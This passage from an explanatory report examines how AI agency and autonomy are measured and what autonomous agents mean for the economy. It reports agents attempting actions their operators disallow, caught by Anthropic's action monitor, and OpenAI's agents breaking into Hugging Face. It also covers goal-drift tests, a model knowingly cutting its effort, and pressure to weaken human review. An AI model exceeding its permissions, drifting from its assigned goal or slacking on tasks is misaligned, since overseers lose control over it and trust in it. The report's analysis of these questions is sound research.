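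Claude also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic therefore describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. If so, how independently an agent works depends only partly on the developer's design.

Among customers' agents, 73% of tool calls (individual uses of a tool, such as running code) appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes detected a person where there was none, so the true share involving a person is probably below 73%. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where approving each of many steps is less practical.

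### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how far it had handed AI research over to AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way to give outsiders a view of AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement.

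Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The company compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If the models overrate AI's contribution by a constant amount, the rise is more trustworthy than the 26%. But a change in the rating model or in how staff keep records could distort the rise too.

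The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. Like the automation levels for cars and trains, the index starts from a list of what people do.

| Figure | What it measures | Relevance to agency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of AI research | Automation | Indirect, since leading a task involves choosing many of its steps |
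| Over 90% at AL3 or above | Automation | Slight, since people may still direct the work closely |
| Length of turns | Time without direction | Direct, on one dimension |
| Automatic approval in 20% to over 40% of sessions | Permission | Shows what users allow, not what the agent does |
| Claude's requests for clarification | How often the agent returns a decision to its user | Direct, on autonomy |

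The 26% could rise without any increase in agency if staff gave the same model more of the tasks it could already lead. None of the figures measures whether Claude forms its own end goals or how hard it tries when something blocks it.

The index also doesn't measure how much faster research goes as a result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from AI's own help. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development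 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If both findings are right, AI can have a large effect on the pace of research while people still make the most important contributions.

### Competition and the choice of level

A developer that is free to choose a low level of autonomy may lose time or customers by doing so. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. The article cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

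1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose writing code takes 60% of a team's time and reviewing it takes 40%. Writing the code ten times as fast makes the whole process about 2.2 times as fast, and even instant writing would make it only 2.5 times as fast. To go any faster, the team must review more quickly or review less. As models improve, human review takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and the team becomes more tempted to remove it.

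The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier AI development. A company would have less need for proof that its rivals were slowing down if it could slow down without putting itself at a disadvantage.

Competition does not always favour more autonomy. ExxonMobil would bear the losses from corrupted data or a badly equipped well, so it has a reason to limit the agent's permissions. That incentive is weaker when an agent's mistakes mostly harm other people. Certificates might correct this if customers or regulators required them, but a developer would otherwise have little reason to seek a certificate for a low level of autonomy. Competition can make the choice of level expensive, but that doesn't mean capability determines the level.

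### What a permission leaves open

A permission specifies what an agent is allowed to do, but the agent may try to do something else. Some permissions are instructions the agent itself has to follow, such as asking before it takes a consequential action. Others are restrictions that separate software enforces, such as withholding a password. Level 4 relies heavily on instructions, because the agent must recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list recognising such actions as an unsolved problem. They also worry that users will approve requests without reading them, and that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit this to gain more autonomy.

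Anthropic enforces some of its permissions with a monitor that screens every action by its research agents before it takes effect. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the monitor examined more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. The total doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, how many were harmless and blocked by mistake, or how many harmful actions got through. But it is direct evidence that agents attempt things their operators do not allow. OpenAI's agents went much further beyond their permissions when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

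Developers can therefore decide how much autonomy to authorise and how strictly to enforce it, but an agent's conduct also depends on the model. The research assistant's ratings describe it as its developer has set it up. At level 1 it rates low on persistence because the user deals with every obstacle, so its behaviour there reveals little about what the same model would do alone. To find out, researchers have to give a model a goal, put something in its way and observe how hard it tries.

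## Tests of how strongly an AI system pursues a goal

One way to measure agency is to compare what a system does with what it would do if it were pursuing a particular goal. The ratings in the earlier cases rest mostly on descriptions of systems, which may exaggerate how autonomous a product is. Behaviour is better evidence, but the same behaviour can have different causes.

An AI system may score low on a test because it lacks the capability or because it has the capability but doesn't use it, and the score doesn't show which.

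### Predicting actions from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It defines a system as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that one could predict the system's actions by assuming it was optimising for that outcome.

The observer first proposes a goal and writes it as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. She then works out how a system with that goal would act. A clumsy system can have a goal too, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of skill from random to perfect. For each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves the corresponding average utility, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the skill. For a single decision, this behaviour chooses action *a* in situation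 *s* with probability

*p*ᵦ(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*u*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*s*, *a*′)),

where *u* is the expected utility and the sum covers all the available actions. When β is zero the choice is random, and when β is very large the system almost always picks the best action. The measure is then

MEG = max E[log *p*ᵦ(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

where *n* is the number of actions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the maximum is over all values of β. The second term is the score for guessing at random. With several decisions, the terms add up, and *u* also reflects later outcomes.

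In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, which requires β = log 2. This prediction's average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19.

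| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |

The result in the last row arises because a mouse that avoids cheese 80% of the time is as predictable as one that seeks it equally often. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative when performance is worse than random would distinguish the two.

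MEG is best understood as an amount of evidence. Over ten such decisions, the 80% mouse scores 1.9, which means that its choices are typically about seven times as probable if it is pursuing the goal as they would be if it were choosing at random. Longer tasks can provide more evidence, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on simple programs in a grid of 40 squares, where the goal was in one corner and wind could blow the programs towards a cliff. MEG fell towards zero as they made the programs act randomly more often. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

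A test's result depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little. An observer can also miss a goal by not thinking of it. A low score therefore means a lack of evidence for the proposed goal, and the system may still have a goal.

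### Separating ability from its use

MEG does not separate ability from effort, since a system that pursues a goal clumsily gets a lower score than a skilled one. Tom Everitt, who also worked on MEG, addressed this problem in a later project. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their formula is

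GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*꜀ − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*꜀ is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than random.

The models worked with virtual blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors on that test to simulate how well it would choose blocks for the tower if it measured them just as carefully.

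Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. A model whose measuring skill would allow 16.8 centimetres, but which achieves 16.2, scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A worse measurer that could manage only 16.0 centimetres, and does, scores 1. It builds lower towers but makes full use of its ability. (These figures are invented.)

In another task, the model was given the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. The last task was the harder version with unknown heights.

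Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

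High ability did not guarantee a high score. Two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Conversely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on that task without completing it perfectly.

Long conversations can make language models less accurate, which might explain the results. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves, so conversation length doesn't fully explain the results. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't bring it close to full use of its abilities. Its results got worse when it was told that its answer didn't matter.

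Another test measured persistence directly by having the model build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed once it reached a certain height. The model could then rebuild the tower or give up. Models with higher goal-directedness scores tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, at least within one toy environment.

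Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, which could also explain the missing effort. In that case, measuring each block once satisfied one goal at the expense of another. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model was equally careless on both, the researchers would underestimate its ability and its score would be too high. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, which can look like persistence. Newer models might also behave differently. Everitt and colleagues tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's responses.

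### Keeping to a goal under pressure

A longer task gives an agent more chances to lose track of its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this "goal drift" in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals, over runs of more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and were under pressure to change course, but some kept to the goal much better than others.

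*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most of the latest models resisted such pressure. In one simulation, an agent traded stocks to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, and recent models largely kept to that goal. But when the researchers gave these models the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued its behaviour instead of returning to the goal. Persistence therefore depends on an agent's situation as well as on the model. Companies could see the same drift when one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

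Greater persistence isn't always desirable. *Inherited Goal Drift* notes that a model's inability to keep a goal for long currently limits the risk from deception. A model that drifts from its user's aim might also drift from a harmful one.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

A system may act sensibly on mistaken beliefs, just as a driver trying to reach the station may take a wrong turn because her map is wrong. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model read a text version of a maze and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to dense walls.

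The model made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from descriptions of games to associate keys with progress. If so, this association interfered with the goal in its instructions.

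To examine how the model represented the maze, researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that reads information from a larger one's internal activity. The probe predicted whether each square contained a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. About 70% of its predictions were correct, and it usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the decoded map, so many of its failures may have come from a poor picture of the maze. Some wrong moves would fit the map by chance, though, because several moves can be equally good. The map also does not fully explain the model's moves, which overall fitted the real maze slightly better than they fitted the map (about 87% compared with 82.5%).

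Another probe tested for plans. After the model had reasoned about the maze, the probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe's accuracy was 41.5%, but it was better at predicting sequences of five or more moves than it was afterwards. At that earlier stage, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

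A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Arghal and colleagues altered the activity inside the model to see whether its moves changed. Altering one layer at the places where the probe had read the map didn't change the moves. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. So although they found a map in the model, they didn't show that it guides the model's moves.

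### A proposal for legal limits on agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that regulators measure agency from a model's internal activity and limit it by law. They divide agency into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks.
- Independent operation: how far it proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
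- Goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal when obstructed, changing its methods as necessary.

A probe would measure each dimension, and an "agency slider" would control it. For example, if *h* is the model's internal state at some layer and *v* is a direction associated with persistence, the slider would replace *h* with *h* + α*v*. A positive α should make the model more persistent and a negative one less so. The software would keep adjusting α until the probe gave the desired reading.

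Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and make companies carry insurance priced according to a system's agency. They could also set a ceiling for all developers. The limits need not be low on every dimension. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure should have little independence and few fixed preferences, but high persistence to make it reliable.

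Boddy and Joseph report no experiments, so they have not yet shown that the probes measure agency or that the sliders control it. They rely on earlier research by Yida Chen and colleagues, who built similar sliders for a chatbot's internal picture of its user, including the user's age, gender and education. Persistence may be harder to find than these traits because it is a pattern of behaviour over many steps. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the method needs testing on different kinds of agents.

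The maze experiment gives some reasons to doubt Chen's method, which uses linear probes. These probes can only add up weighted signals. In the 11 × 11 mazes, a linear probe read the map with 39% accuracy, compared with 76% for the more complex probe. Single-layer changes also failed, which shows that reading information doesn't guarantee being able to control behaviour with it. But the maze probes looked for positions rather than persistence, so the sliders could still work.

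Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that probes can find goals, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probing the activity within one large model, where similar information may have a consistent form. It is more relevant to a legal ceiling, which would need readings that are comparable across different companies' models.

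### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizon is a better-known measure of AI agents, but it mainly measures capability. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the original procedure. METR paid people to do a set of tasks and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It then gave the same tasks to twelve language models.

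A curve relates each model's success to the length of the task. One suitable form is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model completes half of the four-hour tasks and 80% of the one-hour tasks.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is roughly threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x Year* puts the more recent rate at about tenfold a year. METR's own January estimate is a doubling every 89 days since 2024, or about seventeenfold a year.

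These figures are uncertain, especially for the best models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to test such long horizons properly. The figures also depend on the choice of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes on the original set and 60 minutes on the revised one. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.

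Even an exact time horizon would be little evidence of who sets the goal, because METR assigns every task and decides what counts as success. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs without direction, because it is based on how long humans take to do the tasks. The same model might also need constant approval when a company uses it for similar work.

Time horizons have some bearing on agency, because a model can't usually complete a day-long programming task without choosing many steps and recovering from errors. But METR's scores combine this with knowledge and skill, so a model's score could rise because it makes fewer errors, even if it gets no better at recovering from them. Boddy and Joseph make a similar criticism of agent benchmarks in general, including METR's. A combined score also hides lack of effort. Models in the original study could fail only by submitting a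 wrong answer, and one that checked its work carelessly would get the same mark as one that couldn't do the task.

### Goals that nobody assigned

Researchers chose the goal in every experiment on language models described here, so the results are little evidence of whether such models form their own goals. MEG could in principle help, because it can also be used when the goal is unknown. A program then searches many possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues have tried this only in their small grid, and warn that the calculation may be impractical in complex environments.

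*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), by an independent researcher, proposes a simpler test of whether a system acts on its own initiative. The scale rates systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, and scores idle behaviour separately from behaviour during use. To earn the highest ratings for idle behaviour, a system must pass the "Idle-Gap Test", which removes the trigger for its activity. For example, an assistant that tidies its user's files every night because a timer starts it should stop when the timer is removed, but if it carries on, the timer doesn't explain its behaviour.

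| Test | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the steps? | How long without direction? | Does it persist when obstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | Can suggest what the goal is, not where it came from | Indirect evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Block building | Researchers set it | Some evidence | Within one task | Tested by the falling tower |
| Goal drift | Researchers set it | Little evidence | Some evidence, over long records | Tested by competing goals |
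| Time horizon | METR sets it | Some evidence | Little evidence | Some evidence, mixed with skill |
| Idle-Gap Test | Some evidence | No evidence | Direct evidence | No evidence |

### Does agency depend on the observer?

All these tests require somebody to decide what counts as the system and what counts as its goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a choice by the observer, and these choices make up a "reference frame".

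Whether a thermostat counts as an agent can depend on how an observer describes it. She could treat the boiler as part of the thermostat or as part of its surroundings. Whether the thermostat originates its actions depends on which causes she includes in her model. She could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing that. She could also say that a working thermostat adapts, because its output changes with the temperature, or that it doesn't, because its rule never changes.

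The argument about goals is the strongest of the four. Any behaviour fits some goal. A rock rolls downhill exactly as it would if it wanted to reach the bottom. Indifference to every outcome is also mathematically consistent with anything a system does. An observer needs some principle beyond the behaviour itself to rule out such explanations.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Further experiments, such as offering the mouse bread, could rule out some of these goals, but there is always a more detailed description left to test. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

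Abel and colleagues call the observer's choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. They offer a philosophical argument rather than a proof, and they suggest that observers might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain behaviour. Dennett uses the same test, and some frames do much better on it than others, because assuming a goal helps an observer predict what a mouse will do but not what a rock will do.

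Speed, like agency, depends on a frame of reference, and speed cameras still work because drivers and police agree to measure it relative to the road. A relative measurement can therefore be right or wrong once people agree on the frame. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames and nobody has such rules for agency.

If Abel and colleagues are right, a test can still compare systems within one frame. Everitt and colleagues gave eight models the same blocks, tools and goal, and found that every model measured less carefully during a larger task. That finding doesn't depend on a theory of agency. Researchers could also repeat a test on successive versions of a model to see whether it had become more persistent. They could not use the test to assign the model a single level of agency that would hold in every setting.

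This is a practical problem for legal ceilings. A chatbot that stops after every reply acts only briefly without direction, but if a short program sends it the word "continue" whenever it stops, the two together can run all day. A law that measured only the chatbot would not cover the combination, so a developer could stay under the ceiling by moving part of the agent into other software. The ratings on the four agency questions avoid this problem by treating the whole product as the system, including its software but not its user. This boundary is also a choice, but it is useful for predicting what the product will do when its user is not watching.

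## Economic models with and without autonomous AI

Shavit and colleagues expect AI to have larger effects as it becomes more agentic, but they do not estimate how much larger. Economists can compare the same economy with and without autonomous AI only in a model, and the result depends on their assumptions.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents do any job at least as well as a person, work without oversight and can replicate themselves. Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes, not forecasts, and assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition causes no disruption.

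Output *Y* depends on capital *K*, the level of technology *A*, and labour. In Tool World the labour comes from *H* human workers:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*AH*)^0.65.

In Agent World, *N* agents join them, each as productive as ω people:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A*(*H* + ω*N*))^0.65.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has and how much of it each agent needs. Firms spend between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on hardware, and its price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of the 2025 price. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also replicate themselves, which Sytsma represents by letting each unit of hardware support more agents as prices fall.

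Research improves technology, but new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents also do research themselves, and each is worth between 1 and 20 human researchers.

Most of these values are very uncertain, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different combinations.

| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
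|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045, but a few runs with explosive growth greatly raise this average. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 65% larger. In 2% of the runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because the agents are inefficient and hardware is scarce.

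Growth is fastest when agents take over research. Agent World grows only a little faster than Tool World if agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but the difference in growth reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045 if they make up at least 90%.

### Wages and labour's share in the RAND model

Sytsma reports no figures for wages or labour's share of income, and says the model does not address distribution. But the equations have implications for wages and labour's share if employers pay people and agents according to what they add to output.

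The model fixes capital's share at 35%. In Tool World, people receive the other 65%, and their wages grow in line with output per worker. In Agent World, the 65% covers agents as well as people, so people's share of income is

65% × *H* / (*H* + ω*N*).

If agents do as much work as all the human workers, those workers receive 32.5% of income. If agents do nine times as much, the workers receive 6.5%, and the agents' owners presumably receive the rest of labour's share.

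A smaller share of income need not mean lower wages, because total income also grows. But suddenly doubling the effective workforce would raise output by 57% and cut human wages by 22%, since twice as many workers would share the same capital. Later investment and better technology could raise wages again.

### Separating autonomy from capability and replication

Agent World's agents are both more capable and more autonomous than Tool World's tools. Sytsma assumes one agent can do the work of up to ten people, because it could work around the clock (about four times a person's hours) and at roughly twice the speed. The number of agents also grows as hardware gets cheaper, while the benefit of tools depends on the number of human researchers.

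The number of AI agents can greatly affect economic output even when their autonomy stays the same. Suppose that each agent is as productive as a person and that capital and technology stay fixed. One agent for every hundred workers would raise output by 0.65%, while ten agents for every worker would raise it to nearly five times its original level.

Sytsma's analysis of the simulations supports this. The best predictor of the difference in growth is how many agents a unit of hardware can support. Investment in hardware and the agents' skill at research also matter.

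This growth still requires autonomy, because in the model extra AI systems would add nothing to the workforce if each needed a person to operate it. But no simulation varies autonomy while holding capability and replication constant, so it is unknown how much of the average 3.8-point difference in growth comes from autonomy alone.

The effect of tools may also be larger than in Tool World, where they raise output only by helping researchers. In that model, software that let an accountant finish twice as many audits would have no direct effect on output.

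### Workers and solvers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) isolates autonomy better because it compares autonomous AI with AI that can only advise, holding the AI's knowledge and the available computing power constant.

Their model describes firms that do knowledge work. Each task involves a problem of unpredictable difficulty, and a person's knowledge *z*, from 0 to 1, is the fraction of problems she can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people become "workers", who attempt the tasks, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help when a worker is stuck. In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers might draft contracts and bring the difficult clauses to a partner.

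Each request takes up a fraction *h* of the time that a task takes, whether or not the solver knows the answer. Workers with knowledge *z* ask for help on 1 − *z* of their tasks, so one solver can support

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. If *h* is one half and the workers can solve 60% of problems, she can support five of them.

Autonomous AI can be a worker or a solver, or complete tasks alone, while advice-only AI can only be a solver. In both versions, firms have more computing power than people can use by working with AI.

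Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with a population whose knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and with *h* set to one half. Basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems, like a worker, and advanced AI can solve 85%, like a solver. The results below come from solving their equations, with a completed task worth 1. The output figures also assume enough computing power to run three AI agents per person.

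| | No AI | Basic, advice-only | Basic, autonomous | Advanced, advice-only | Advanced, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Wage of the most knowledgeable | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Output per person | 0.69 | 0.70 | 2.04 | 0.87 | 3.26 |

### Who gains and who loses

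Basic autonomous AI harms the least knowledgeable people. It competes with them for routine work, and the best human solvers leave to support AI workers, so the people who remain as workers get help from less knowledgeable solvers. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply their expertise to the work of many cheap AI agents.

Advice-only AI has the opposite effect. It doesn't compete for routine work, and its advice is free because there is more computing power than anyone can use. With that advice, someone who could solve almost nothing alone can solve as many problems as the AI can. The most knowledgeable people lose in this example because the AI competes with them as an adviser, though they can gain in other cases.

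Advanced autonomous AI helps the least and most knowledgeable people. The least knowledgeable earn more than they would without AI, but only half as much as they would with an equally advanced AI that only gives advice. Firms must pay for an autonomous AI's advice because the AI could be completing tasks instead. People whose knowledge equals the AI's always lose from autonomous AI. When the AI is advanced, their wage falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

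Ide and Talamàs prove that autonomous AI always produces more output than advice-only AI. Advice-only AI needs a human worker to advise, and most of the computing power goes unused. In the example, the advanced adviser uses less than a tenth of the available power.

This extra output goes mainly to the owners of computing power. Under advice-only AI, all income goes to wages, since the model has no other capital and unused computing power has no price. Under advanced autonomous AI, wages are 22% of income, and the average wage is lower than under advice-only AI even though output is nearly four times as large. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of three agents per person, and more computing power would widen the difference in output.

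Ide and Talamàs use the model to explain conflicting evidence about AI and jobs. In several studies they cite, AI assistants helped the least skilled people most. But after ChatGPT's release, employers advertised fewer office jobs that required little knowledge and more that required a lot. The first pattern fits AI that acts as an adviser, and the second fits AI that acts as a basic autonomous worker. However, something other than AI could have caused the change in job advertisements. In slides for the Bank of Spain, Ide and Talamàs (2025) suggest measuring an AI system's "Action Quotient" as well as its intelligence, so researchers can compare similar systems.

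### How much tools could achieve alone

The physicist Max Tegmark argues that controllable AI tools could bring transformative advances in areas such as health care without the dangers of uncontrolled general AI. Electricity has already had a large economic impact without agency. In Ide and Talamàs's example, an advanced AI adviser raises output by 26% compared with no AI.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, provide further support in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. Their model of the American economy has one variable for how much AI improves a task and another for whether AI does the task alone or assists a worker. To a first approximation, the rise in total factor productivity by 2030 is

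0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*,

where 0.6 is labour's initial share of income, *m* is the share of tasks that AI can affect, *d* is how much of that work people actually do with AI, and *a* is the gain on each task, in logarithms. In their middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Whether AI works alone does not enter the formula.

It does affect GDP, because automation attracts more investment, and it affects who receives the income. Putting the middle scenario's values into their approximate equations, and changing only whether AI assists or replaces workers, gives these results for 2030:

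| | AI always assists | AI always works alone |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +5% | +10% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +5% | +2% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.7% | 55.3% |

Tools therefore produce roughly half the GDP gain and a larger wage gain. This comparison assumes that AI improves a task equally whether or not a person is involved, which may be untrue. The three scenarios published by Korinek and colleagues do not isolate the effect of automation, because AI's capability and use increase along with it. Across those scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% to 32% higher than without AI, the average wage is 0.7% to 9.7% higher, and labour's share is between 59.4% and 45.2%.

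### Human time as a bottleneck

The independent researcher Gwern argues that agents will outperform tools and therefore be more economically efficient. One reason is that using a tool takes a person's time, which becomes a bottleneck as AI gets faster. Human review of code at Anthropic is an example. In both Tool World and the advice-only economy, the number of people limits what AI can add.

Under the formula for a solver's team, one expert can support about 3 basic agents or 13 advanced ones if they ask for help only when they are stuck. If she had to check every task, and each check took as long as answering a request for help, she could manage only two agents, however good they were. Checking everything therefore means giving up more agents as AI improves, which adds to the competitive pressure on companies to loosen their agents' permissions.

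Neither model includes the main benefit of supervision, which is catching harmful mistakes. In Ide and Talamàs's model a failed task produces nothing, and Sytsma assumes that agents are safe. Sytsma does estimate that the unmodelled benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025, depending on attitudes to risk, to make up for its lower output through 2045. He considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative includes a risk of catastrophe.

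Other bottlenecks would remain if AI no longer needed human supervision. Korinek and colleagues assume that research still depends on physical work that AI cannot do. Even in their most extreme scenario, faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030. Sytsma instead assumes that AI agents can replace human workers completely, which is one reason his highest growth figures are so large.

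### The link between autonomy and impact

| | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the steps? | How long without direction? | Does it persist when obstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or adviser | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Autonomous AI worker | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Agent World agent | Medium | High | High | High |

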